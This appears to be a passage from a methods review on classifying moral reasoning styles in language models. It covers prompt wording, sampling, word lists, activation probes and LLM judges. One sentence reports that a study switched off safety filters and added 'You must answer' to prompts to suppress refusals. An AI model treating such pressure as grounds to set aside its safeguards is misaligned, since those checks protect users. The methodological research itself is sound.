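### How a prompt plants a style

Because a language model continues its prompt, words in the prompt make related words more likely in the answer. If the prompt asks about "consequences", the answer will probably discuss consequences, and a coder will count it as consequentialist. Similarly, asking about "duties" will probably produce an answer that is counted as deontological. The percentage of answers in each category therefore depends on the prompt's wording as much as on the model.

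*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B judges someone who rejects a job offer at the last minute. When the prompt asked only for reasoning and a label, the model opposed the rejection and cited an implied contract with the employer. When the prompt named care ethics and Schwartz's psychological theory of ten basic values, the model supported the rejection, and its reasons included "relational care" and "Self-Direction", one of Schwartz's values. Chakraborty and colleagues count this as an improvement because "support" is the correct label in their dataset, but for someone classifying styles, it is an example of a model repeating the vocabulary it was given.

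A prompt can supply the moral vocabulary that later appears in a model's answers, and this is easy to overlook. In the later version of *One Model, Many Morals*, one prompt tells the model that it is an expert in utilitarian ethics and should choose by overall welfare. Another explains that deontology concerns duties and rules. The judge then scores the model's explanations for utilitarianism and deontology. Because the researchers used equivalent prompts in all six languages, the prompts may also have made the results look more alike across languages.

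The response form in the negation audit has a similar effect. The model had to score the act's adherence to laws and its positive and negative consequences before writing any reasons. Elkins and Chun point out that the form was identical for all four wordings, so it cannot explain the differences between them. But anyone who classified those explanations by style would probably find too many appeals to law and consequences.

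A neutral prompt for the permit case could read:

> A woman has applied for a permit to open a small shop. An official says the review may take another two months and suggests that an unofficial fee would shorten it. A complaints office usually settles cases within three weeks. What should she do, and why?

The prompt gives the model no role and names no theory or type of reason. The question "What should she do" leaves every course of action open. The choice of facts can still affect the answer, because the model can only use the details it is given about the case. This version includes how the complaints office performs, but not whether anyone depends on the shop's income. A researcher who wants to give care ethics an equal chance should add such a fact and keep all the facts the same for every model.

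| Wording to avoid | Style it favours | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Considering the consequences, should she pay?" | Consequentialist | "Should she pay? Explain your answer." |
| "What is her duty here?" | Deontological | "What should she do, and why?" |
| "Would paying be fair to other applicants?" | Liberal philosophical | "Is it acceptable for her to pay? Explain." |
| An option that reads "Pay, since the office is failing" | Institutionally diagnostic | An option that reads "Pay the fee" |

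No wording is perfectly neutral. "Acceptable" may suggest a lower standard than "right", and asking whether paying would be wrong may prompt objections. A study should therefore use several wordings, including one with the opposite polarity, and report the results for each. A small pilot can also test whether a doubtful phrase prompts a particular style, by comparing how often that style appears with and without the phrase.

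### Access, temperature and refusals

Most researchers reach commercial models through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. A chatbot app usually adds the company's own system prompt, and may add web search or memories of earlier conversations. Elkins and Chun used no system prompt, Ding and colleagues wrote their own, and Hota and Jokinen ran open models with a tool called Ollama, so their results may not match what someone sees in an app. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations sampled the deployed product, but its users all asked different questions. To describe what users receive while keeping the questions constant, a researcher should ask them in the app itself, start a new conversation each time, turn memory off, and record the date, because companies can update a model without changing its name.

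Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. At 0 it always picks the most probable piece. Elkins and Chun ran their main test at 0.7 and repeated it at 0 with seven models. The index rose by 0.13, although they trust only the direction of that change because it comes from an older calculation. They conclude that random sampling had been hiding instability. Part of the rise may instead come from the model always giving its more likely answer at temperature 0. If a model endorses an act 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another when sampled randomly, the difference may grow from 20 points to 100 at temperature 0. It is better to test at the temperature people will actually use, with enough repeats to measure how often the model gives each answer.

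Asking a model the same question several times can show whether its style varies, which a single answer cannot, and reduces the effect of chance on the results. If a model uses a style in half its answers to a question, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of times the question is asked. That is 22 percentage points for 5 answers, 16 for 10 and 9 for 30.

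Refusals can also distort a sample. Ding and colleagues switched off safety filters where they could and ended every prompt with "You must answer". Elkins and Chun discarded responses that did not fit their format. In an extended set of models, Gemini 3 Pro gave usable responses to only one of the 14 dilemmas, so they excluded it. It is better to retry only technical failures, such as empty responses, and to include refusals in the total, counted separately for each model and wording. People should check those counts. When Elkins and Chun tried using GPT-4o mini to label answers, it matched the human stance labels on 81% of them but never used the labels for uncertainty and refusal.

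### A sampling plan in numbers

The number of answers in a study says little about what it can show. The numbers of dilemmas, wordings and repeats matter more.

| Study | Models | Dilemmas | Wordings | Repeats | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkins and Chun | 16 | 14 | 4 | 30 | 26,880 |
| Ding and colleagues | 14 | 27 | 10 | 1 | 3,780 |
| Hota and Jokinen | 5 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 300 |

Consider a plan with 40 dilemmas, 3 wordings, 5 repeats and 4 models. It produces 2,400 answers, or 600 per model. Suppose coders label 30% of model A's answers institutionally diagnostic. If a diagnostic answer scores 1 and any other answer 0, the variance of the scores is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The researcher can divide it into three parts, working upwards from the repeats (all the figures are invented):

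1. Repeats: calculate the variance within each group of five answers to the same dilemma and wording, and average it over all the groups. Suppose the result is 0.0975.
2. Wordings: average each group of five, then compare the three averages for each dilemma. Suppose their variance is 0.042. Chance differences between repeats would produce 0.0975 / 5 = 0.0195 of this, which leaves 0.0225 for wording.
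3. Dilemmas: average all 15 answers to each dilemma and compare the 40 averages. Suppose their variance is 0.104. Subtracting 0.0225 / 3 for wordings and 0.0975 / 15 for repeats leaves 0.09 for dilemmas.

The uncertainty of model A's 30% depends on how many of each the plan includes:

0.09 / 40 + 0.0225 / 120 + 0.0975 / 600 ≈ 0.0026

The square root is about 0.051, so the 95% interval is 30% plus or minus 10 points. Treating the 600 answers as independent would give plus or minus 4 points, which is far too precise. Most of the uncertainty comes from the dilemmas, so doubling the repeats would hardly help. Using 100 dilemmas with 3 wordings and 2 repeats would still take 600 answers per model, but would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 7 points. In the negation audit, Elkins and Chun had 1,680 answers per model but only 14 dilemmas, so the interval for Claude Haiku 4.5's index of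 0.71 runs from 0.49 to 0.92.

A researcher comparing two models should subtract one model's rate from the other's on each dilemma, since both models answered the same dilemmas. Suppose model B uses the diagnostic style in 42% of its answers, 12 percentage points more than model A, and the differences for individual dilemmas have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 40 dilemmas, the standard error is 25 / √40, or about 4 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 20 points.

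These calculations assume that the effect of a wording varies from one dilemma to the next. A wording might instead push every dilemma in the same direction, and adding dilemmas would not average that out. The researcher should therefore also show each model's rate under each wording:

| Model | "Is it acceptable?" | "Would it be wrong?" | "What should she do?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 31% | 31% | 30% |
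| B | 40% | 43% | 43% | 42% |
| C | 20% | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| D | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

With the variances above, the difference between two wordings for one model has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Model A's 3-point shift could easily be chance, but model C's 18-point shift could not. A and C have the same average, but only A's rate is stable across wordings. Model B leads under every wording, which is good evidence of a difference between models. If it led only under "Would it be wrong?", the result would mainly be about that question.

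A multilevel logistic regression can replace the separate steps by estimating all these sources of variation together. The table is still needed, because three wordings are too few to estimate reliably how much answers vary across wordings in general. The four models were not randomly sampled from all models, so the conclusions apply only to those four, in the versions and on the dates tested.

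## Labelling with word lists, sentence similarity and internal activations

The sampling plan above produces 2,400 answers, which would take people weeks to read and label. A program can score them in minutes by counting moral words or by comparing each sentence with example sentences for each ethical framework. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for a style in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. None of these methods requires a person or an LLM judge to read each answer, and the same text always gets the same score. However, they can mislabel answers that use similar words but make different arguments.

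### Counting words and comparing sentences

A moral word list assigns words to categories, and a program counts how often words from each category appear. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, built to compare sermons from liberal and conservative American churches, sorts 295 words and word stems by moral foundation. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) describes later lists that are longer and score words by degree. One gives each of 3,270 words five probabilities, one for each foundation, based on how often 557 crowdworkers highlighted the word in news articles as an expression of that foundation.

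Sentence similarity relies on an embedding model, like the one in Anthropic's study of Claude's values, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The program compares two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A cosine of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. An answer can therefore score highly for deontology without containing the word "duty". Some tools combine word lists with embeddings. For example, *Constructing Vec-tionaries to Extract Message Features from Texts* (2023) extends validated word lists with word embeddings, because lists alone miss context and cover only the words their developers chose.

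### Mahajan's pipeline

Mahajan (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, used both methods on three open models (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B). Each model answered each of three dilemmas ten times, giving 90 answers. The dilemmas were between public safety and a patient's privacy, between reporting safety violations and keeping confidentiality, and between openness about a biased hiring system and protecting its algorithm.

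The program scored each answer for eleven frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and care ethics:

1. It counted words from each framework's list, adjusted for sentence length and converted the counts to proportions. This gave a word score, d.
2. It compared every sentence with three to five model sentences for each framework and combined the best matches. This gave a similarity score, s.
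3. It added the two as v = s + 0.4d.
4. It divided each v by the total, so that the eleven shares added up to 1.

The two sets of categories did not match exactly, so Mahajan assigned consequentialist words to utilitarianism and deontological words to Kantian deontology. The deontological list also covers rights, so an answer about applicants' rights gets a larger Kantian share even if its argument is contractualist.

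An invented example with three frameworks shows how much the word list can matter:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Care ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score, s | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Word score, d | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| s + 0.4d | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Share | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

In this example, utilitarianism leads on similarity alone, but deontology overtakes it once the word list's weight exceeds about 0.29. A researcher who chose a weight of 0.2 would therefore label the answer utilitarian, while one who chose 0.4 would label it deontological. Mahajan picked 0.4 because the later clustering was most consistent around that value. Agreement with human labels would have been a better reason, but the study has no human labels. Mahajan also describes a weight of 1 as relying entirely on the word list, but in the formula it counts both scores equally.

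Mahajan uses the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each framework's share, to measure how widely an answer spreads over the frameworks. Entropy is 0 bits if one framework has a share of 1 and is highest, at log₂ of the number of frameworks, if all shares are equal. The shares in the example give about 1.49 bits out of a possible 1.58. The similarity scores alone also give 1.49, although a different framework has the largest share, so entropy does not measure which theory an answer relies on.

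### Differences between the three models

| Model | Entropy (bits) | Reasoning steps | Steps per sentence | Moral terms | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.83 | 10.3 | 0.32 | 8.4 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.80 | 6.4 | 0.15 | 5.8 | 0.89 |
| QwQ | 2.81 | 18.1 | 0.27 | 9.4 | 0.93 |

The models differed significantly in reasoning steps, steps per sentence and moral terms (p < 0.001 for each). The program finds steps by searching for connectives such as "because" and "therefore", so these measures describe how long and how explicit an argument is. The models did not differ significantly in entropy (p = 0.912) or in the ratio of the largest share to the second largest (p = 0.349).

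Mahajan nevertheless concludes that DeepSeek-R1 favours rules, that Gemma balances several principles and that QwQ adapts most to context. The entropy figures do not show that Gemma is more balanced, and an earlier passage in the paper describes Gemma's moral emphasis as narrower. The paper does not give each model's average share for each framework, so readers cannot settle the question.

The cosines in the last column of the table can make each model look more consistent than it is, because shares are never negative, which pushes cosines up. For example, an answer with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and another with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 have a cosine of 0.89, even though their leading frameworks differ.

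A separate set of word lists measured which safety concerns the answers stressed. Answers from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 stressed protecting individuals most, those from Gemma stressed immediate harm slightly more, and systemic risk made up only about 3% of the total for each model. Some of these numbers are based on very few words. In the hiring dilemma, DeepSeek-R1's ten answers had a mean systemic risk score of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.316. Since scores range from 0 to 1, one answer must have scored 1 and the other nine 0. A single matching word could have given that answer its score of 1, if it contained no other word from the safety lists.

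### Three clusters and an ablation

To look for recurring styles, Mahajan described each answer by twelve numbers, the eleven framework shares and the systemic risk score. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced these to two dimensions, and K-means sorted the answers into three clusters. Mahajan named them:

- Rule-based conservatism: deontology dominates.
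- Balanced integration: the shares are fairly even, and the answers raise several safety concerns.
- Contextual pragmatism: the answers stress immediate harm and individual protection, and adapt to the case.

The algorithm grouped the answers without labels, and the cluster names are Mahajan's interpretation. The third name relies on scores for immediate harm and individual protection, which were not among the twelve numbers used for clustering. The clusters may also partly reflect the three dilemmas. Words about collective welfare made up between 33% and 47% of the safety language in the privacy dilemma, depending on the model, and at most 13% in the other two. The paper's plots colour the answers by model and by cluster, but not by dilemma, which would show whether "pragmatic" answers are mostly answers to one question.

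Mahajan then removed the word list to see what changed (an ablation), repeating the clustering with its weight set to 0. The Adjusted Rand Index between the groupings with and without the word list was 0.475, with a 95% interval from 0.346 to 0.645. The index checks, for every pair of answers, whether both groupings put the pair together or both keep it apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

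Suppose both versions had three clusters of 30 answers. If six answers left each cluster and split evenly between the other two, the index would be about 0.48, so 0.475 is roughly what we would see if 18 of the 90 answers changed style. The lower and upper ends of the interval correspond to about 24 and 12 changed answers. The real clusters may be less even in size, but a fifth of the labels is a lot to change by including or leaving out a word list.

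The clusters also became less distinct. The silhouette score, which is near 1 when answers are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, fell from 0.665 to 0.400. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, which does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, gave similar results, with an index of 0.461.

These results suggest that the word list did not create the grouping by itself. They are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because both versions use the same similarity scores, which guarantees some agreement. Setting the weight to 0 in the formula also leaves in the systemic risk score, which itself comes from a word list. The most important limitation is that the index compares the method only with itself, so both versions could make the same mistake and still agree. Nobody read the 90 answers to check whether those in the rule-based cluster argue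 from rules.

### Words without their context

Four invented sentences about the permit case show how word counts go wrong:

| Sentence | What a word list is likely to count | What the sentence contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not a question of rights or fairness." | Rights, fairness | It rejects both as the basis for a verdict. |
| "The official claims that the fee serves the greater good." | Utilitarianism | It reports somebody else's argument. |
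| "Paying would harm other applicants." | Utilitarianism, deontology or care, depending on the list | A reason that fits all three. |
| "Complaints here go nowhere." | Nothing | The fact on which a diagnostic verdict would depend. |

Rehbein and colleagues give an example of the second problem. A conservative German politician told parliament that the Greens had already called for "fair digital markets". A program would count "fair" as the speaker's own value, but the speaker was describing another party's position. Chatbots often set out several views before choosing one, or without choosing, so this mistake could be common in their answers.

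To test word-based measures, Rehbein and colleagues asked trained coders to mark moral language in German party manifestos on immigration, culture and the media. None of the measures captured the trends that the coders found. The coders marked overlapping passages 75% to 80% of the time but chose exactly the same words less than half the time, and manifestos are a different kind of text from chatbot answers. Even so, the result makes it hard to trust an untested word list. The Moral Foundations Dictionary is another reason for caution, because its developers reported that it failed to find distinctive moral content in American convention speeches.

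The same word can also mean different things to different speakers. In *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, Kraft and Klemmensen used sentence embeddings, which take some account of the surrounding words, to show that liberal and conservative politicians attach different meanings to the same moral terms. But embeddings can still miss differences in meaning. An embedding model will often place "The office answers complaints" and "The office does not answer complaints" close together because they share a subject and most of their words, even though they support opposite verdicts in a diagnostic answer.

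### When similarity scores look like breadth

Mahajan treats high entropy as a sign that an answer draws on many frameworks and may be more nuanced. The three models averaged about 2.8 bits, which is the entropy of an answer that draws equally on seven frameworks. The maximum possible was 3.46 bits.

But similarity scores can produce high entropy even when an answer makes only one argument. The model sentences for different theories are all about right and wrong, so any moral sentence somewhat resembles all of them. Suppose an answer argues only from duty, and its similarity scores are 0.32 for deontology, 0.29 for utilitarianism and 0.27 for care ethics. The shares are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, and the entropy is 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three theories. Long answers may make this worse, because each additional sentence could match any of the theories.

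A researcher can check for this by scoring texts whose framework is known, such as short arguments a philosopher has written from a single theory. If those also score about 2.8 bits, the method gives roughly that score to moral text in general.

The same caution applies to shares from other sources. Huang, Kwak and An had an LLM judge divide 100 points among five frameworks at each of four reasoning steps. Average entropy was 93% to 94% of the maximum, which they interpret as genuine engagement with several frameworks. However, the leading framework at each step received only 23.5 to 28.7 points on average, compared with 20 for an even split. A judge that spreads its points cautiously would produce similar entropy. The calculation also averages the four steps before measuring entropy, so an answer that used a different single framework at each step would reach 86% of the maximum without weighing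 two theories together.

### Reading a style from activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per piece. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a label from these numbers. The probe learns a weight for each number, and the weights form a direction. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a text's position along that direction.

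In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for one direction for the style of a moral question and another for the verdict in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1). The questions came from existing collections of moral scenarios. Half mentioned a rule ("Given the social rule that…"), and half asked about outcomes and effects on the people involved. In each half, "acceptable" was the correct verdict for half the questions. Without this balance, rule questions might usually have the verdict "unacceptable", and a probe that appeared to detect style could be detecting only strictness.

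In Qwen, positions along the style direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the question's framing and 0.03 with the verdict that the source collections count as correct. Positions along the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.86 with that verdict and 0.02 with the framing. The other two models gave similar results. Qwen's own answers matched the collections' verdicts only 61% of the time, so the verdict direction should not be taken as showing what the model decided.

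Shi also added the style direction to Qwen's activations while the model was answering, a technique called activation steering. This moved the model's judgments about 2.3 times as much as adding a random direction did. Each of ten scenarios had a rule question and a consequence question with opposite correct answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Steering raised correct answers from four to seven on the ten rule questions and left them at eight on the ten consequence questions. With so few questions, a gain of three is only suggestive. Removing the directions had almost no selective effect, so the model does not seem to need them for its judgments.

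### Question wording or moral reasoning?

The style probe was perfect on test questions built from the same templates as its training questions, but so were two classifiers that only used word frequencies. Shi therefore wrote 32 items with new phrasings:

| Method | Correct on familiar templates | Correct on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written keyword rules | 88% | 75% |
| Activation probe | 100% | 59% |
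| Single-word frequencies | 100% | 50% |
| Word-pair frequencies | 100% | 44% |

Shi concludes that the probe generalises beyond the vocabulary of its templates. The evidence is thin, since the probe got 19 of 32 answers right (59%), and guessing would often do as well. Simple keyword rules got 24 right. Shi also trained the probe on three sources and tested it on a fourth, holding out each source in turn. It scored at least 90% on three of the held-out sources and 52% on the other, where the rule and consequence questions had nearly identical openings.

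A result more relevant to classifying answers is that, when the prompt was neutral, the position along the style direction did not predict which style the model used in its answer (r = −0.056, p = 0.79). Those two figures imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, Shi has shown only that the models are sensitive to how a question is asked, and calls the result "moral reasoning style sensitivity" instead of attributing a moral theory to the models.

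Huang, Kwak and An came closer to labelling a model's own reasoning. They trained probes on the activations at the end of each reasoning step to predict the mix of five frameworks in that step. The probes' errors were 17% to 22% smaller than those of a baseline that always predicted the usual mix for that step. At the final step, the probes identified the leading framework 63% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 67% in Qwen2.5 72B. But this test used the LLM judge's labels as the correct answers. The probes can show that something in the activations corresponds to those labels, but any mistakes in the labels carry over to the probes.

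Other studies use more categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found a separate direction for each of the five moral foundations in 14 open models. Steering along these directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common-sense morality in six models. They found that the deontology probes partly worked on virtue scenarios and that the probes depended partly on surface features of the test templates.

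### Comparing a direction with its rival

A direction named "Kantian" may represent moral theory in general. Xu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their Kantian direction was the difference between activations under an instruction to apply Kantian deontology and activations under a neutral instruction. They built a utilitarian direction the same way. An LLM judge then scored every steered answer for both theories.

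Telling a model to use one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, but steering with the Kantian and utilitarian directions moved both scores in nearly the same way. At the lower steering strength, a fifth to more than half of the paired answers were identical word for word. Only 5% to 8% of each direction's squared length was specific to its theory, and most of the rest reflected a general request to apply some ethical framework. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it can find a difference.

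Xu and Sun object that Shi attributed the steering effect to the framing without testing a competing framing as a control. The objection has some merit, but their main result does not apply directly to Shi's direction, which comes from comparing rule questions with consequence questions, so anything the two framings share should largely cancel out. Xu and Sun also tried the axis that separates their two theories. It produced only about a tenth of the separation that a plain instruction did when applied at the same strength as the original directions.

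All of these methods need the model's weights, which companies do not release for many of the chatbots people use. Huang, Kwak and An could probe Llama and Qwen but had to judge GPT-5 by its text. Shi used small models in a compressed 4-bit form and tested only one contrast, between "rule" and "consequence". Institutionally diagnostic reasoning can appeal to both, so it does not match either label.

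A researcher could look for an activation direction for the diagnostic style by starting with pairs of answers to the same permit question, one diagnostic and one procedural, that use the same institutional vocabulary and reach the same verdict. The researcher should then test the probe on new cases, such as a hospital or a tax office, and compare its results with those of a keyword list. If the list does as well, using the activations has not improved the labelling.

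## Labelling with a language model as judge

Because a language model takes the whole passage into account, it can often be used to distinguish answers that accept a reason from those that reject it, which a word list cannot do. It can also apply a codebook to far more answers than people could read. Samway and colleagues used an LLM judge to label the reasons models gave in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Huang, Kwak and An used one to score each step of a model's reasoning for five ethical frameworks. Both teams compared the judge with people, but only on small samples.

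### Instructions for a judge

A researcher first decides what text to give the judge. Samway and colleagues gave it the model's reasoning without the dilemma, so the same instructions worked whether the reasoning was written before or after the verdict. In the permit case, the judge should also be given the question, because otherwise it cannot distinguish facts about the complaints office stated in the question from the model's assumptions. It should not be given the name of the model that wrote the answer.

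The judge also needs a list of labels with definitions. In a pilot study, Huang, Kwak and An gave GPT-4o-mini a definition of contractualism that prioritised relationships, empathy and vulnerable people, which they acknowledge is closer to care ethics. The judge labelled 35.5% of final reasoning steps contractualist, the largest share for any framework. In the main study, which used Scanlon's definition, contractualism did not have the highest average score at any step. The judge and some of the models also changed between the two studies, so the new definition may not explain all of the difference.

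The judge can give a label immediately or reason first. In the self-driving car study, it wrote a brief analysis and then listed its labels, separated by semicolons, with the most relevant first. The fixed format lets a program read the labels, and the analysis helps a person investigate labels that look wrong.

Researchers usually set the judge's temperature at or near 0. Samway and colleagues used 0, and Huang, Kwak and An used 0.1 for framework scores. A low temperature makes the labels more repeatable but not more accurate, since a judge that mislabels an answer at temperature 0 will probably give it the same wrong label again. For one task, Huang, Kwak and An took the median of three ratings at temperature 0, which adds little because the three ratings will probably be the same.

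The program that runs the judge can introduce errors too. In an early version of their analysis, Huang, Kwak and An looked up answers by scenario without checking which model had written them. For 61 scenarios, the judge received a mix of two models' answers as if it were one answer. They found the mistake and kept 113 of the 180 ratings. Storing the model's name, the exact text and the label in one record makes such errors easier to catch.

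Instructions for the permit codebook could read:

> Read the question, the answer and the codebook. First quote the part of the answer that the verdict depends on. Then explain in one or two sentences which definition it meets. Do not label a reason that the answer rejects, attributes to someone else or mentions without relying on. End with "Label:" and one label from the codebook, or two if either reason alone would support the verdict.

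### How MoralLens works

Samway and colleagues call their method MoralLens. They based their dilemmas on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million human judgments about whom a self-driving car should save. In each of the 640 dilemmas, a car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups of one to five people, such as a boy or an elderly man. The dilemmas vary the people's gender, age, social status and fitness. In half of them, one group is larger than the other.

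Most models answered every vignette five times at temperature 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled their reasons with the 16 rationales described earlier. The study reports 425,600 answers from 85 models, with an average of 1.72 rationales per answer.

The main measure is the consequentialist–deontological gap, which is the consequentialist share of the rationales minus the deontological share. It runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). Samway and colleagues weight each rationale by 1 divided by its position in the judge's list. Suppose the judge lists "Max Number of Lives", "Egalitarianism" and "Save the Vulnerable", in that order:

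1. The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 1.833.
2. The first rationale is consequentialist, so the consequentialist share is 1 / 1.833 = 0.545.
3. The other two are deontological, so the deontological share is 0.833 / 1.833 = 0.455.
4. The gap is 0.545 − 0.455 = 0.09.

The gap would be −0.33 if all three labels counted equally and 1 if only the first counted, so the order in which the judge lists its labels greatly affects the result.

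### Checking the judge

Two graduate students in machine learning labelled some of the answers by hand. The judge had a precision of 0.845 against their labels (the share of its labels that the students also chose), a recall of 0.859 (the share of the students' labels that it also chose) and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.820.

These are good scores for 16 overlapping labels, but one student labelled only 64 answers and the other only eight. Their kappa of 0.808, which measures agreement beyond chance, comes from those eight. If the 64 answers had about 1.7 rationales each, there were roughly 110 labels in total, an average of seven for each of the 16, which is too few to judge accuracy on the rarer ones. All the answers came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with the reasoning before the verdict, so the check does not cover post-hoc explanations, although the study's best-known result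 depends on them. F1 also ignores the order of the labels, which determines their weight in the gap.

Some of the labels in the examples that Samway and colleagues print are visibly wrong. In one example, a model had to choose between an elderly woman and an elderly man. It considered future contributions and dependents, noted that it had no information about either, and chose the woman because society may tend to prioritise women. The judge labelled the answer "Max Future Contribution" and "Max Dependents". Its instructions were to identify the rationales present, and it apparently included two that the model had mentioned but could not use.

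Another model had to choose between saving five men and saving five homeless people. It chose the homeless people, but wrote that a random choice would be least biased and that the group of higher social standing might be slightly preferable. The judge assigned the labels "Pick Randomly" and "Save the Underprivileged". The second label fits the model's choice but contradicts its reasoning.

The gap stays the same if the judge replaces a label with another from the same theory, such as "Egalitarianism" with "Pick Randomly", which both count as deontological. But the gap can change if the judge misses a label, adds a wrong one, lists labels in the wrong order or replaces a label with one from the other theory. It would therefore be useful to calculate the gap from the human labels for the same answers and compare it with the judge's.

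### Group size and capability

Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological reasons when they were equal. Some difference is almost inevitable with this list of rationales, because "Max Number of Lives" cannot favour either of two groups of equal size, and picking at random makes most sense when the groups are evenly matched.

To find out whether more capable models reason differently, Samway and colleagues compared the gap with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They found no significant relationship across all vignettes (r = −0.233, p = 0.22). However, higher-scoring models were more consequentialist when the groups differed in size and more deontological when they were equal, and these trends largely cancelled out in the average gap. The researchers report a t-test for the divergence (p < 0.001)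 but do not specify whether it compares the two averages or the two trends, and only the trends bear on capability.

Smaller models also tended to be more consequentialist than larger models from the same family. Samway and colleagues suggest this may be because smaller models receive less safety training, but they did not test this explanation.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

In one version of the prompt, the model reasoned first and then gave its verdict. In the other, it gave the verdict first and then explained it. The average gaps across all models were:

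| Subject of the vignette | Reasons before the verdict | Reasons after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| All | 0.052 | 0.230 |

Samway and colleagues find that reasoning traces are more deontological than post-hoc explanations. The difference appears in all four subjects and is statistically significant overall (p < 0.001). They also conclude that the traces favour deontology, but the consequentialist share of the traces is, on average, 0.052 higher than the deontological share. If no rationale had the label "Other", 53% would be consequentialist and 47% deontological.

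The order also changed the verdicts. When one group was larger, models saved it 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% of the time if they decided first. Models that reasoned first therefore gave more deontological reasons but saved more people, which seems odd, since counting lives is a typical consequentialist argument. "Egalitarianism" may help explain this. MoralLens counts it as deontological, but the idea that all lives have equal value also supports saving five people instead of one. Models that used this rationale more often also saved the larger group more often.

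The different verdicts make the reasons harder to compare. A model that chooses to save one doctor instead of five criminals cannot justify its choice by the number of lives saved. It may instead cite the doctor's future contribution to society, and it could well leave out the equal value of all lives, which would count against its choice. Both changes would make its explanation look more consequentialist. Some of the shift may therefore come from the verdicts that models had to defend. Comparing only answers with the same verdict would help to separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of order.

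The two prompts also differed in one word. Models kept writing the "Scratchpad" section first even when the prompt put the decision first, so Samway and colleagues renamed it "Reasoning" in that version. The new heading could also have affected the reasoning style.

How often a model saved the larger group correlated more strongly with the rationales in its reasoning traces than with those in its post-hoc explanations. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that traces give more insight into how a model decides, but acknowledge that a correlation cannot show what caused the verdict.

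### Reasoning models and training stages

Reasoning models learn in training to work through a problem before they answer, without being prompted to. Samway and colleagues compared six of them with similar ordinary models prompted to reason. The average gap was −0.08 for the ordinary models and 0.09 for the reasoning models. It was higher for the reasoning model in five of the six pairs (p = 0.041 overall), and all six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their counterparts.

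The clearest evidence comes from two versions of Qwen 3, because a user can turn reasoning on or off in the same model. Turning it on raised the gap by 0.17 in one version and 0.22 in the other. Whether reasoning traces lean towards deontology therefore depends on the kind of trace.

Developers usually train chatbots in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Four models had public versions from both stages:

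| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Preference optimisation made the three larger models more deontological and the smallest, Instella, more consequentialist. All four saved the larger group more often afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that size or training data could explain why Instella differs, but four models are too few to tell.

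### Following frameworks through four steps

MoralLens produces one set of labels for all the reasoning in an answer, so it cannot show how an argument develops. Huang, Kwak and An labelled each step of the reasoning separately. They used 400 scenarios from each of three collections. In Moral Stories, the model chooses the more moral of two actions. In ETHICS, it judges, for example, whether an excuse is reasonable. In Social Chemistry 101, it rates someone's behaviour on a five-point scale.

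GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about each scenario in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. Huang, Kwak and An chose four steps because 61% of answers had that many when the number was not fixed. They removed the words "consequences and harms" from the third step of an earlier prompt to avoid suggesting a moral theory.

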